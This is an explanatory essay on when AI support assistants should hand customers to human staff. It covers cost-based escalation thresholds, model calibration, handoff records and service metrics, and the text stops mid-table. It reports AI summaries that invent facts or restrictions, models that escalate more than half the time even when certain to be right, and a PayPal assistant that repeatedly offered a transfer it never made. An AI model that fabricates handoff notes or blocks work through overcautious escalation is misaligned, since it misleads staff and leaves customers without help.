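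*To escalate, or not to escalate, that is the question* (Yarullin, 2025) describes how Intercom replaced a general language model with a small classifier trained on four million examples. At each turn, the classifier decides whether to let Fin answer, offer a person or escalate immediately. It also gives one of eight reasons and identifies any operator guideline that applies. It handles about 90% of cases with over 98% accuracy, and a large language model handles the rest, which are mostly very long or complex. In a randomised comparison with the earlier system, the new system made the decision half a second faster and raised the share of conversations that Intercom counts as resolved.

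If 95 turns in 100 should stay with Fin, a classifier that never escalated anyone would be 95% accurate, so accuracy above 98% may be less impressive than it sounds. Yarullin says that adjusting the thresholds reduced missed escalations but doesn't give precision or recall. A language model produced the training labels for at least some of the company's earlier models, and a classifier trained on such labels can learn that model's systematic errors. The post's reasons for escalating are anger, a request for a person and a matching guideline, none of which describes a calm customer who has tried everything. Intercom's first version also blocked escalation on a customer's opening message unless a guideline allowed it, which would have stopped the broadband customer from reaching a person straight away. The company's outline of Fin lists another classifier that sorts user feedback into positive,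 negative or none, which might catch a polite "no, still the same".

A program could keep a list of the relevant standard answers instead of a single count, record the evidence for closing each one, and escalate once none was open. Language models can already write something like this themselves. In a telecom conversation from *XYEval*, a customer who can't send picture messages demands to speak to a person. The agent first works through the remaining checks, then notes that it has tried the network settings, a reboot, Wi-Fi calling and app permissions, and transfers the customer. A list kept by software would remain when the conversation history was trimmed, and the program could remove closed answers from the search results before the model suggested them again. The program would need a way to reopen answers if the customer's situation changed, for example after the operator lifts a suspension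 on the line.

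## Deciding when another attempt is worth making

A list of open answers shows an assistant when it has nothing left to try, but not whether the last open answer is worth trying. Suppose the only fix left for the broadband customer works for one person in ten. Whether the assistant should suggest it or hand the customer over to a person now depends on how likely the fix is to work and how bad a failure would be.

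### The escalation threshold

*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) derives a rule for this choice from two losses. Handing over incurs a loss L, for the time of the person who takes the case. Acting incurs no loss if the action is right and a loss W if it is wrong, where W is larger than L. If the chance of being right is p, the average loss from acting is (1 − p)W, which is less than L when p > 1 − L/W. The value 1 − L/W is the escalation threshold, the chance of success below which the assistant should hand over. The paper's first theorem is that this is the only threshold that minimises the expected loss, provided the system is perfectly calibrated.

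The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two costs. It is 50% if a wrong action costs twice as much as a handover, and 75% if a wrong action costs four times as much. For an action that could cost 50 times as much, such as deleting records that the company can't restore, the threshold is 98%.

The second theorem covers systems that are consistently over- or underconfident. Suppose the threshold is 50% and an assistant overestimates every chance of success by 20 percentage points. It will then act whenever the true chance is above 30%. At a true chance of 35%, acting costs 1.3L on average, whereas a handover costs L. An assistant that underestimates by 20 points hands over cases it has up to a 70% chance of solving. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that the expected cost rises as the bias grows in either direction. It rises slowly at first, because the two choices cost almost the same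 near the threshold. If cases are spread evenly across the range of chances, doubling the bias quadruples the extra cost.

### An illustrative example

The numbers in this example are invented. Of 1,000 customers who contact a company, 900 have a standard problem and 100 have a problem that no standard answer solves. Each standard answer solves a standard problem 70% of the time, regardless of which other answers have failed.

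The first answer works for 630 of the 1,000 customers, or 63%. That leaves 370, of whom 270 have a standard problem. The second answer works for 189 of the 370, or 51%. Each round solves some of the standard problems but none of the other 100, so the chance that the next answer will work keeps falling.

| Failed answers so far | Customers remaining | Share with a standard problem | Chance that the next answer works |
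|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 90% | 63% |
| 1 | 370 | 73% | 51% |
| 2 | 181 | 45% | 31% |
| 3 | 124 | 20% | 14% |

If W is twice L, the threshold is 50%, so the assistant should try twice and then hand over, even if it has other answers left to try. Handing every customer over at once costs an average of L per customer. One attempt lowers that average to 0.74L and a second lowers it only slightly more, to 0.73L, but a third raises it to 0.80L.

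W has to include everything that follows a failure. In support, that usually means the wasted attempt, which mostly takes up the user's time, and the person who is still needed afterwards. If the wasted attempt adds w, then W is L + w and the threshold becomes w/(L + w). Setting W at twice L therefore assumes that a wasted attempt counts as much as the person's time. If an operator made that assumption but left the person out of W, W would equal L, the threshold would be zero, and the assistant would never hand over.

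A customer who arrives with two real failures should be counted among the 181 in the table, not the original 1,000. The next answer has a 31% chance of working, so the assistant should hand the customer to a person immediately. An assistant that ignores those failures assumes a 63% chance and makes two more attempts. If it chooses two answers the customer hasn't tried, the average cost is about 1.9L, compared with L for an immediate handover. If it repeats the two that failed, and they fail again, the cost is 3L.

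In practice, answers are rarely independent. Related fixes, such as a restart and a reset, tend to fail together, and operators usually put the most likely fix first. Both would make the chance that the next fix works fall faster than in the table. But that chance can also rise after a failure. If a fault has only two possible causes, ruling out one makes the other certain.

### Doubt about the user's report

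The assistant may not be sure that the two earlier attempts were real. Suppose there is a 65% chance that both were, in line with the update claims that van Harten and colleagues checked, and a 35% chance that neither was. An answer the customer hasn't tried now has a 42% chance of working, up from 31%. That is below 50%, so the assistant should still hand over. It should make another attempt only if it thinks the chance that the earlier ones were real is below about 41%.

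Repeating a step that the customer says they have done is less likely to help than trying a new one. It can help only if the customer's account is wrong, so it has about a 22% chance of working.

A question that settled whether the customer had really made the attempts would be more useful. The assistant could then hand over the customers who had made them and treat the others as new arrivals, which in this example would save about 9% of L on average. That saving could easily justify a short question about what happened when the customer tried the step, but it would not justify taking them through both steps again.

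### When the next step could raise the estimate

In the example, each failure lowers the chance of success, so the assistant gains nothing by waiting. Other steps can raise that chance. After two failures, asking whether the connection also drops over a cable might reveal that the problem is a standard one, and the next fix would then have a 70% chance of working. So the question can be worth asking even when another fix isn't worth trying.

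Optimal stopping is the mathematics of deciding when to stop gathering evidence and act. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) applies it to a small language model that can pass its task to a larger model, not a person, partway through an answer. Each step is a token, one of the fragments of text that a model produces in sequence.

The small model keeps a running estimate of the chance that its finished answer will be right. Shaikh first compares handing over now with finishing alone. Let q be the chance that the larger model is right, G the cost of handing over and k the cost of each remaining step. The small model should hand over when its estimate is below q − G/W + (steps remaining) × k/W. At the last step, this threshold is q − G/W, which would equal DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju's threshold if the larger model were always right. A less reliable helper lowers the threshold, so the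 assistant should hand over somewhat less readily if staff can solve only 90% of the cases they receive.

This comparison leaves out the value of waiting for evidence. Good and bad news balance out, so one more step doesn't change the estimate on average, but either kind of news can lead to a better decision. Shaikh accounts for this by working backwards from the last step. At each earlier step, Shaikh compares the loss from handing over with the expected loss from taking one more step and then choosing well. The best policy still uses a threshold, but the threshold changes over time.

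It doesn't have to change steadily in one direction. In a simulation of 40 steps with a very small penalty for each step, it stayed between 2% and 8%, then jumped to 75% at the last step, when no more evidence could arrive. When the penalty was ten times larger, it stayed near 100% for the first 20 steps, fell to about 20%, then rose to about 30% just before the end. A larger penalty favours handing over early, while more informative steps favour waiting. Every step takes up a support user's time, so the simulation with the larger penalty is probably the closer comparison.

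Shaikh's test on real models used a constant threshold, so nobody has yet shown how much the changing one helps in practice. The small model solved 62% of 257 programming tasks alone. When it handed a larger model every task where its estimate fell below 50%, the two together solved about 75%. They produced slightly less text than the small model had alone, because the small model abandoned many failing answers early. The larger model could solve only 54 of the 97 tasks that the small one had failed, so handing over the other 43 would have achieved nothing.

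Calibration mattered more than the exact rule. When Shaikh made 30% of the failures in the simulation look like successes to the small model, accuracy fell from 95% to 86%. The share of queries handed over also fell, from 47% to 37%, although just as many needed handing over.

### The thresholds of eight models

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju also measured how language models make this choice when nobody gives them a threshold. They tested eight models from four families on records of human decisions. The four main tasks were to predict whether a guest would cancel a hotel booking, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether readers would label a comment toxic, and which of two films a person would prefer.

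Each test had two turns. In the first, the model read a case and a hint, for example that 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700 were approved, and predicted the outcome. In the second, it saw its own prediction and chose whether to implement it or escalate to a person. The researchers varied the accuracy stated in the hint to estimate each model's implied threshold, which they defined as the accuracy at which it escalated half the time.

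The thresholds ranged from 53% for GPT-5-mini to over 100% for Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B. A threshold over 100% means that, on the fitted line, the model would escalate more than half the time even if its predictions were certain to be right. These prompts didn't specify how bad a wrong action was compared with a handover, so most of the thresholds would suit some operator. GPT-5-mini's 53% suits one that considers a wrong action about twice as bad as a handover, while Llama 4 Maverick's 92% suits one that considers it about 12 times as bad. An operator that switched between these models without changing its instructions could see a very different number of handovers.

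Model size didn't predict the threshold. The larger Qwen3.5 model was 25 percentage points more cautious than the smaller one, but GPT-5-mini was 38 points less cautious than the smaller GPT-5-nano.

To infer each model's estimate of its own accuracy, the researchers removed the hint and compared the new escalation rate with the earlier results. The models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and test condition, or 66%. Averages could hide large errors. GPT-5-mini's overall estimate of 80% was close to its actual accuracy of 78%, but its estimates were up to 38 points too low on loans and up to 27 points too high on comments. An operator couldn't fix both errors by raising or lowering the threshold for every task at once.

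These figures are rough. The self-estimates assume that a model responds to its own sense of accuracy as it does to a number in a hint, and some models' escalation rates rose and fell unevenly as the stated accuracy increased. The tasks were also simple yes-or-no predictions, whereas a support assistant chooses among many replies over several turns and rarely gets a reliable hint. None of the eight models is among the strongest of late 2026. Still, because the thresholds followed no pattern, there is good reason to measure a model's threshold before deploying it, particularly since DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju shifted thresholds with prompting and fine-tuning.

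### What human gatekeepers do

Researchers in operations management studied this decision long before language models made it. They use the word gatekeeper for a first-line worker who either treats a customer's problem or refers the customer to a specialist. Shumsky and Pinker (2003), in *Gatekeepers and Referrals in Services*, model a gatekeeper whose chance of success falls as problems become more complex, and find the referral rate that is best for the firm. Lee, Pinker and Shumsky (2012), in *Outsourcing a Two-Level Service Process*, count a gatekeeper's failed attempts as a separate "mistreatment" cost, alongside staffing and customers' waiting time. This cost corresponds to w in the example.

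In Shumsky and Pinker's model, the gatekeeper knows how hard each case is and the firm doesn't, so the firm has to influence referrals through pay. They find that a bonus based only on the referral rate doesn't always produce the best result, so the firm may also need to pay for the number of customers served. This is probably because a worker can meet a referral target without working through many cases.

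Paying workers per solved case encourages them to keep quick cases and pass on slow ones, even those they could certainly solve. Hathaway, Kagan and Dada (2021) show this with a simple model in *The Gatekeeper's Dilemma*. A worker earns 100 points for each solved case. The first attempt takes 10 units of time and succeeds in half of cases. If it fails, a second attempt is certain to work but may take longer. When another customer is always waiting, a worker who transfers every case after a failed first attempt earns an average of 5 points per unit of time. If the second attempt takes 30 units, a worker who always makes it earns only 4. Making the second attempt earns more than transferring only if it takes less than 20 units.

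For an AI assistant, the same pay would have the opposite effect. An assistant can serve many customers at once, so a long case doesn't delay the next one. A vendor that earned a fee for each solved case would gain from any further attempt with some chance of success and would have little reason to want a transfer. Payment for results does have advantages. *Service Outsourcing* (Zhou and Ren, 2010) reviews a model in which an outside call centre that earns a fee for every call makes no effort to solve problems. A fee for each solved call raises its effort, though not to the best level, because the call centre bears the full cost of that effort and gets only part of the benefit.

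Penalties for transferring can discourage it too much. In an online experiment with 273 participants, Hathaway and colleagues deducted 10 points from some of them for each transfer. Some drop in transfers was justified because the penalty made them less worthwhile, but when both choices were worth the same, transfers fell by about 14 percentage points more than the payoffs justified. This gap was much smaller when the better choice was obvious.

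The researchers began this work after a US bank introduced a scorecard that tied call-centre workers' bonuses and shifts to their call transfers. For calls about online banking access, the median worker's transfer rate fell from 13.6% to 8.9% within six months. Hathaway and colleagues suspect it may have fallen too far, but they can't tell from transfer rates alone. A language model may not overreact to penalties as people do, but an operator could still set the model's target transfer rate too low.

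*Algorithmic Gatekeeping*, an INSEAD working paper, compares people and software in this role. A person can pick up cues in conversation that never enter the company's data, but the way they are paid may distort their referrals. In the paper's model, software does better when that distortion is large compared with the value of the cues. Software earns no bonus, but its decisions still depend on the costs the operator gives it.

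### Estimating the costs

The threshold may look more precise than it is, because operators rarely know L or W. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju acknowledge that they assume known, fixed costs and that real costs can be uncertain or depend on the situation.

However, a rough ratio is often enough. In the example, two attempts are best whenever a wasted attempt costs between about 46% and 104% as much as the person's time. The exact costs matter less the more a user has already tried. For a customer who arrives with three real failures, an immediate handover is best unless a wasted attempt costs less than about 16% as much as the person's time.

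A fixed rule such as "transfer after two failed attempts" is right for some costs and wrong for others, so an operator that adopts one still assumes a ratio between those costs without writing it down.

Companies can learn some of what they need while the assistant is running. *Learning When to Automate* (2026) models a service platform that has to discover how effective its chatbot and its staff are as it operates. Records of how each performs would improve the estimate of p, but they wouldn't show how bad ten minutes of failed troubleshooting was for a particular customer. The customer knows more about that, and someone who asks for a person is probably indicating that another attempt would be worse for them than the wait.

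A wasted attempt can also do more harm later in a conversation. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) reports a field experiment in Alibaba's customer service. When a case went to a person because it was beyond the AI's abilities, repeat contacts and customer ratings were statistically indistinguishable from those in chats that people handled throughout, although the chats took longer. When a case went to a person because software had detected frustration or scepticism, staff were much less able to restore the quality of service. The frustrated customers may have had harder problems, so the delay in bringing in a person may not explain the whole difference. If it explains part of it, a third failure does more harm than the first, and the threshold for another attempt should rise as failures accumulate. If the third wasted attempt in the example were twice as bad as using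 the person's time, the threshold for making it would be 67% instead of 50%.

### Whose costs count

The operator pays for the person's time, while the user bears much of the burden of a failed attempt. The user may also have to wait in a queue for a handover, so a long queue is a reason to try a little longer. But an operator that counts only its own expenses will set w close to zero, which makes the threshold w/(L + w) close to zero as well.

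*Customer Service Operations* (2026) describes chatbots that make every programmed attempt that applies before transferring a customer to a person, because the chatbot's own time costs almost nothing. In its model, which draws on interviews with a company called BlackBeltHelp, developers choose which attempts to program by weighing costs and benefits. This is a sensible way to save staff time, but each attempt also takes up the customer's time.

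The effect on customers can be large. Suppose a failed attempt takes ten minutes of the customer's time and a handover takes ten minutes of a staff member's. If the operator values both equally, the example is unchanged and the assistant makes two attempts. If it values the customer's time at a tenth of the staff member's, the threshold falls to 9% and the assistant makes four. For every 1,000 customers, the two extra attempts avoid 74 handovers but lead to about 230 more failed attempts.

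Some operators may benefit when an attempt fails. *Why Customer Service Frustrates Consumers* (Dukes and Zhu, 2019) analyses companies whose first-level staff have limited authority to compensate customers. A customer who wants more has to escalate, which takes extra time and effort. An article on this research, *Why is customer service so bad?* (2019), describes a call centre whose agents could offer a replacement or check an order but had to tell anyone who wanted a refund to call the US headquarters during business hours. Some customers didn't think the call was worth the trouble, so the company avoided paying them refunds.

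A customer who gives up after a failed attempt takes up none of the operator's staff time. If enough customers give up, W as the operator counts it falls below L, and under the threshold formula the assistant should never hand over, however unlikely the next answer is to work. The same article also cites studies and surveys suggesting that women, African Americans and Latinos may face higher hassle costs when they deal with customer service.

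Making escalation slightly difficult has some merit. According to the University of Minnesota's summary of the research, hassle can discourage illegitimate claims as well as help companies control costs. This argument is stronger for refund requests than for broken connections, since few people would invent a fault to talk to technical support. Companies can also lose customers who give up, so they bear part of W, though often months later and in another department's budget. A public body whose users can't go elsewhere bears even less of it.

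Any operator can reasonably start by counting a minute of a user's time as equal to a minute of a staff member's. This rule is easy to explain, and an operator that wants to give the user's time less weight would have to say so when it sets the threshold.

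## Handing the case to a person

The threshold formulas treat a handover as a single step that always works. In practice, an assistant can rightly decide to escalate and still leave the user without help, because the transfer fails or the member of staff has to start from the beginning.

*Every customer should have the right to reach a human* (Elliott, 2026), a consumer advocate's column, describes a transfer that failed. Amy Pollick lost $125 when hackers emptied her PayPal account. PayPal's automated assistant told her it couldn't process her request and offered to connect her to a person. She typed "Yes", and the assistant repeated the offer word for word. The assistant was right to offer a person, but it made the offer four times and never connected her to one.

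Elliott doesn't explain what went wrong, but several things can fail after an assistant makes its offer. In Twilio's design for phone calls, for example, the transfer tool only stores the case details, and the transfer starts once the assistant's last sentence finishes playing. Twilio tells developers to test the transfer by asking for a person and checking that the case reaches the routing system with its details attached. That test could succeed when nobody is at work, so an operator should also check that a person replies.

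An assistant might instead give out a phone number. The customer then has to call, wait and explain the problem again, and the operator may never learn that the two contacts concern the same fault. A promise that someone will be in touch is no better unless the assistant has opened a case that a particular team must answer. A reasonable test is whether the case would still reach a person if the customer did nothing more. A phone number fails this test, though it may still be the quickest route for someone whose bank card has just gone missing.

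### What the member of staff needs

A complete handoff includes the reason for the transfer, a summary of the problem, a record of what the customer has tried, a route to staff who can act, an estimate of the wait, and an owner for the case until somebody takes it up.

The reason should be specific enough to act on. For the broadband customer, "both fixes on the help page have failed" is more useful than "customer frustrated", because staff who know only that the customer is frustrated may begin with an apology and another restart.

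The record should list each step with its result and the evidence for it. For example, it might include a restart that the customer reported and that appears in the router's log, a factory reset that the customer reported without remembering whether the network name changed, and a note that nobody has tested the connection over a cable. The member of staff can then start with the cable test.

*Handoff Debt* (2026) gives some idea of what such a record is worth, although it studies AI coding agents that take over unfinished tasks from each other. In one pairing, when the first agent had already met a failure and edited the code again, a successor that saw only the code solved 35.5% of 31 tasks. It solved 45.2% with a written summary or structured notes, and 48.4% with the full log. When the first agent had made only its first edit, notes hardly helped. The gains after a failure amount to three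 or four tasks, so they could be chance, but it makes sense to record failed attempts because a successor often can't see them in the finished work. Staff serving several customers at once can't read a full log, so the notes should come first, with the transcript available below them.

The routing labels should separate urgent cases from ordinary ones. Twilio's sample code gives every case the department "support" and the priority "normal". An operator that copied the sample unchanged would send a hacked account and a slow connection to the same department with the same priority.

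Ownership is easy to lose in a handoff. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026) tests what happens to restrictions when AI agents pass work to one another. When a handoff left an unresolved approval to the next agent, a named duty could turn into an optional check. A note that reads "support to follow up" carries the same risk. The note should name a team and a deadline for its reply.

Commercial products already pass on much of this material. According to *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (2026), Microsoft's Copilot Studio sends staff the conversation history, Fin can add an AI-written summary, and Salesforce's Agentforce keeps the whole exchange in one email thread. The paper points out that none of these examples shows that the person receiving the case understands it. Staff could check their understanding by opening with a sentence on what the problem is and what has already failed, which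 the customer can correct.

### Errors in the summary

The most detailed evidence on AI-written notes in live customer service comes from Airbnb. *Incremental Summarization for Customer Support via Progressive Note-Taking and Agent Feedback* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that writes short notes during a support conversation, which staff can correct as they go. Airbnb introduced it at some sites and compared the change in handling time there with the change at its other sites, where staff got a summary only at the end. Handling time fell by 3% overall and by up to 9% in cases that involved three or more members of staff, where each newcomer has to catch up. Airbnb didn't choose the sites at random, so other differences between them may explain part of the gain. Customers' willingness to recommend the company didn't change.

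The AI's notes were also more complete than those staff wrote by hand, scoring 0.871 against 0.624. The score averages three yes-or-no checks of whether the notes include the customer's problem, the solutions staff offered and the promises they made. It doesn't cover the steps the customer took, so a note could get full marks and the customer could still be asked to restart the router again. A separate filter keeps notes about customers' actions, so the notes will often include those steps anyway.

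Stricter checking finds many more errors. In *DIAL-SUMMER* (Ramnath, Chitsazan and colleagues, 2026), specialist annotators marked the errors in 192 summaries of conversations between people and an AI assistant, all written by Llama 3.3 70B, a model from late 2024. About 70% of the summaries contained at least one hallucination, meaning that they added something or misstated what a speaker had said, and 30% left out at least one whole turn. Most types of error affected a single sentence. The conversations weren't about customer support, and the best current models would probably do better.

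But two of the patterns would be especially harmful in a handoff. The summaries most often missed turns in the middle of a conversation, where a second or third failed fix tends to be. And 21% of the summaries presented a speaker's claim as an established fact. If a customer says they reset the router and the summary presents this as fact, staff lose their reason to check.

A model may also invent the reason for a contact. *FECT* (2025) gives an example in which a contact-centre recording contained only a voicemail. When asked why the customer had called, a model answered that it was about "the management system".

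Invented rules could do more damage. *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (2026) examines summaries that AI agents write for their own later use when a long task no longer fits in the model's context. Between 1.2% and 2.4% of the summaries contained a restriction that the record contradicted, and between 0.1% and 1.3% contained an unsupported permission. The true rates may be higher, because the researchers examined only summaries that an automatic rule had flagged. In a support case, a false note that the customer isn't entitled to a refund could prevent an exception that the customer needed a person to grant.

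Reviewers can't be relied on to catch such errors. On 522 Airbnb cases, human checkers found only 46% of the summaries that an expert audit judged untruthful, while GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, found 73%. Most of the summaries that either flagged were accurate. The customer may be better at checking at least the record of what has been tried, so an assistant could show them a short draft and ask whether anything is wrong or missing. Software can also fill in the assistant's own actions from its tool logs, so the model doesn't have to recall them.

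### The Alibaba experiment

*Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, the field experiment from Alibaba's shopping site Taobao, provides the best evidence on what happens after a person takes over. It covers 647 customer service workers and 680,676 chats from August 2024. Halfway through the month, Alibaba gave an AI agent to 302 randomly chosen workers, and the other 345 continued without one.

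The AI handled only chats about standard problems, which made up 5.8% of the total. A worker could watch each of these chats and take over at any time. Two programs also monitored the chats, one for requests beyond the AI's abilities and one for signs of frustration or doubt, and either could pass a chat to the worker. The customer didn't have to join a new queue, and the worker could see the conversation. These conditions make a handoff easier, so a transfer to a separate call centre might well go worse.

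In the chats suitable for the AI, average duration fell by 16.8% and ratings fell by 0.412 points on a five-point scale. Repeat contacts about the same problem within seven days rose by 2.3 percentage points, which wasn't statistically significant. When the researchers grouped the data by hour instead of by day, the rise was 2.5 points and significant, so there may have been a small increase. Because Alibaba assigned workers at random, these averages are good evidence of the system's effects.

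People took over from the AI in 65% of its chats. The researchers sorted the chats by how the takeover came about and compared each one with a similar chat that a person had handled throughout.

| How the takeover came about | Share of AI chats | Duration | Repeat contacts | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software detected a request beyond the AI's abilities | 44.1% | +19.1% | No clear change | No clear change |
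| Software detected frustration or doubt | 8.6% | +40.8% | +6.0 points | −0.928 |
| The worker stepped in unprompted | 12.3% | +9.5% | −3.2 points (weak evidence) | −0.524 |
| Nobody took over | 35.0% | −64.6% | No clear change | −0.858 |

The duration figures are differences in logarithms, and large ones are misleading when read as percentages. In actual percentage terms, chats with frustrated customers were about 50% longer, and chats that nobody took over were about 48% shorter.

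A user who has exhausted the standard answers most closely resembles a customer whose request is beyond the AI's abilities. In those cases, the takeover added time but did not clearly reduce quality. When workers stepped in on their own judgment, ratings fell much less than they did for frustrated customers, and the chats ran only slightly longer.

Better handoffs would not have prevented most of the fall in ratings. Weighting the results by the number of chats suggests that well over half of the fall came from chats that no person took over. Customers in those chats came back no more often than customers served by people, so the researchers suspect that these customers disliked the AI's manner more than its solutions.

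The researchers also argue that workers put less effort into frustrated customers. After taking over from the AI because a customer was frustrated, workers sent 8.9 messages on average, compared with 10.0 when the request was beyond the AI's abilities. They also accounted for 43% of the chat's exchanges instead of 65%. A language model that graded their messages scored them lower on seeking information, offering solutions and taking initiative, but about the same on empathy. The researchers relate this to learned helplessness, in which people stop trying because they expect their effort to achieve nothing.

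That may be right, but timing could produce much of the same pattern, because the software usually detected frustration late in the chat. Dividing the averages suggests that the AI had completed about seven exchanges by then, compared with about three before a takeover for a request it couldn't handle. A worker who arrives after seven exchanges will have a smaller share of the chat even with equal effort, and may have fewer questions left to ask. The number of exchanges after the takeover was nearly the same in both cases, at 5.1 and 5.5. Alibaba also paid for these chats by volume, apparently without the quality bonus it paid for others, so workers had little financial reason to persist with a difficult one.

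The comparison between types of takeover is weaker evidence than the overall averages, because Alibaba randomly assigned workers to the AI but did not randomly assign chats to early or late takeovers. The researchers matched chats on features such as the kind of problem, the tone and urgency of the customer's first message, and the worker's past performance. But customers who send similar first messages can have problems of different difficulty, so the frustrated customers may still have had harder cases. The rating figure for frustrated customers also comes from only 446 rated chats across both groups. And the AI dates from 2024, so a current system would probably reach its limits less often.

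Even so, the results support handing over as soon as the standard answers run out, without waiting for the customer to become frustrated.

Customers may be especially hard for AI to help after an earlier service failure. *The Fast-Talking AI Chat Agent*, from the Harvard Business School AI Institute, introduces a randomised field experiment by Zhang and Narayandas on AI in online chats. According to the Alibaba paper's summary of the experiment, AI assistance sped up replies and improved customers' mood in some chats but did poorly when the company had to make up for an earlier failure.

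### How customers respond to transfers

Customers have good reason to want a person. Kagan, Dada and Hathaway (2025), in *Deploying Chatbots in Customer Service*, asked 400 people about a recent service contact. Chatbots had resolved between 34% and 42% of the requests, and live agents between 79% and 87%. People may take harder problems to live agents, which would make the real gap wider.

But people also dislike transfers themselves. Kagan and colleagues had participants choose between two ways of getting service on a screen, then sit through some of their choices in real time. One option began with a wait, followed by a single stage of service. The other began at once but had a wait and a second stage after the first. In one version of the experiment, all the durations were certain and nothing indicated whether a person or a chatbot provided the service. Somebody who only wanted to save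 time would have picked the two-stage service 5.5 times out of 11, but participants picked it about 4.4 times. They picked it even less often when they couldn't be sure whether they would need the second stage. An operator should therefore try to route an exhausted user to the right team the first time, because a second transfer would be unwelcome even if it were quick.

How the assistant transfers the case also matters. *Customer Service Operations* distinguishes a warm transfer, in which an agent passes on the relevant information before leaving, from a cold transfer, in which the customer arrives without any context. Customers in its survey said they preferred warm transfers even if these meant a longer wait, though none of them actually had to wait. The paper's numerical example uses illustrative values, with time after a cold transfer twice as unpleasant as time with the chatbot and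 time after a warm one 1.25 times as unpleasant. The paper also assumes that chatbots can't make warm transfers, but an assistant that sends an accurate summary comes close to a warm transfer if the member of staff reads it before replying.

In a second experiment, Kagan and colleagues showed some participants the average total time for each route. This raised the share who chose the chatbot by up to 20 percentage points when waits were long, but made little difference when they were short. The result suggests that people use wait estimates. However, the long waits were about 80 seconds in total and participants could choose their route, so the experiment can't show how an estimate affects someone who faces 40 minutes on hold with no alternative.

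The same experiment compared a chatbot that said when it had no solution with one that always suggested something. When waits were short, participants chose the first chatbot more often, by five to ten percentage points where using it would save time. They showed no clear preference when waits were long.

Operators also have to decide whether to tell customers that people are involved. *More Than a Bot?* (Gnewuch, Morana and colleagues, 2023) describes a test of this at a telecommunications company whose chatbot replied by itself only when its confidence was above 95%. Otherwise, an employee approved, edited or rewrote the reply in the same chat window. Employees stepped in this way in 61% of chats. Over two weeks in February 2019, the researchers randomly assigned 8,966 customers to see a message about a human colleague at the start of the chat, when an employee stepped in, at both points,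 or not at all. Customers who saw such a message wrote longer, more complex and more grammatical messages. The chatbot could handle fewer of these, so employees had more work. A follow-up experiment suggested that people changed their style to make a good impression.

That extra work is probably much smaller today. The 2019 chatbot had to match each message to a fixed list of intentions, whereas current language models handle full sentences well. A fuller description also helps whoever takes over. Customers who don't know that a person has joined may keep writing in keywords, even though that person could help them more if they explained the problem. An assistant should therefore tell the customer when a person takes over.

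### When staff are busy or unavailable

A long queue can lower the escalation threshold. It was 50% in the earlier example, where a failed attempt and a handover took 10 minutes each. If the customer also has to wait 30 minutes for a person, the threshold falls to 20%, and a new customer should get three attempts instead of two before a handover.

This assumes that the customer tries the fixes first and queues afterwards. An assistant could instead put the customer in the queue immediately and work through any open answers during the wait. A failed attempt then adds little time, and a successful one frees a place in the queue. Once a customer has no open answers left, a long queue is no reason to offer more standard ones. The assistant can use the wait to collect details that staff will need, such as when the drops began and which devices they affect.

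Rules for human staff don't always suit an AI assistant. *Customer Service Operations* models an agent who can pass difficult cases to an expert while other customers wait. Transferring once the waiting room is half full works almost as well as the best possible policy, because an agent who keeps working on one case holds up everyone behind it. An AI assistant doesn't hold up other customers this way, so a rush of new enquiries gives it less reason to transfer early, and it should pay attention to the queue for staff instead.

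Operators can also give customers some priority in that queue after a chatbot has failed them. Kagan and colleagues modelled giving these customers a wait 10% shorter than that of people who went straight to a live agent. The maximum saving in staffing costs ranged from 11.5% to 14.7%, depending on how capable the chatbot was, because more people were willing to try it first. These savings come from a model fitted to the experiments, and no company has confirmed them. Priority also seems fair to people who have already spent time on failed fixes, as long as urgent cases still go first. *Why Are Customers Averse to Service Chatbots?*, a later version of this research, concludes that a company adding a chatbot also needs to rethink its staffing and queues.

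AI can also free some staff time for difficult cases. After the AI took some of the chats, Alibaba's workers got ratings 0.091 points higher on those they handled entirely themselves, apparently because they switched away from those customers less often. The researchers discuss having specialists supervise the AI. These specialists might notice trouble sooner, but they would deal mostly with customers the AI had already failed to help, which could exhaust them, and they might gradually lose touch with ordinary cases.

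If no staff are available, the assistant should tell the customer before offering a person. It can then open a case and arrange a callback. A callback is probably better than a live transfer when the customer can't stay for the whole wait, or when staff need to investigate before they can say anything useful. The broadband customer's connection drops only in the evening, so an engineer who calls back at eleven in the morning will find nothing to test. The assistant should ask when the fault occurs and book the call for that time, or ask staff to check the line's records for the previous evening.

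A live transfer is better when delay worsens the harm, as it could for someone whose account has just been hacked. An operator that holds people's money needs staff on call for such cases at all hours, or at least a tool that lets the assistant freeze the account until staff return.

A callback counts as a handoff only if the customer has a time window and a case number, and a named team is responsible for making the call. The team also needs a rule for unanswered calls. It could try again at another time and send a message with a way to rebook, and it should keep the case open until it has spoken to the customer or the customer has confirmed that the problem is gone.

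## What counts as resolved, and how metrics reward closing a case too early

Most service metrics count a conversation as finished once the customer stops writing, and few require the customer to confirm that the problem is gone. But people stop writing both when a fix works and when they give up. Ending a case while the problem remains is called premature closure, and it can count as a failure or a success depending on which metric the operator chooses.

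The deflection rate is the share of enquiries that never reach a human queue. *Resolution Rate vs. Deflection Rate*, a buyer's guide from the company behind the Fin assistant, gives the example of a customer who opens the chat, reads a help article and closes the window. This counts as a deflection even if the customer phones an hour later. The containment rate is the share of conversations with the assistant that end without reaching a person. A customer who gives up raises both rates.

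The resolution rate should be the share of conversations in which the assistant solved the problem. Operators can rarely observe this directly, so they use a substitute, such as the customer's thanks, a period of silence or a language model's reading of the transcript. The choice of substitute determines whether a case counts as resolved when the customer gives up.

First-contact resolution is the share of problems solved without the customer having to come back. Some operators estimate it from surveys, and others count a problem as solved if the customer doesn't contact them about it again within a set period. Under the second method, if a customer gives up and never returns, the problem counts as solved on first contact, and the repeat-contact rate stays low.

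A satisfaction score averages the ratings of customers who answer a survey. *How metrics are calculated*, a page in the documentation for Gorgias, a helpdesk for online shops, gives a formula that leaves out tickets with no survey response. A customer who gives up and ignores the survey therefore does not affect the score.

### Hiding the route to a person

In this invented example, an assistant solves the customer's problem in 600 of 1,000 conversations and passes 150 to staff. The other 250 customers leave with their problem unsolved. The operator then moves the button for reaching a person behind two more menus, and 100 of the 150 customers who would have reached staff give up.

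| | Button easy to find | Button hidden |
|---|---|---|
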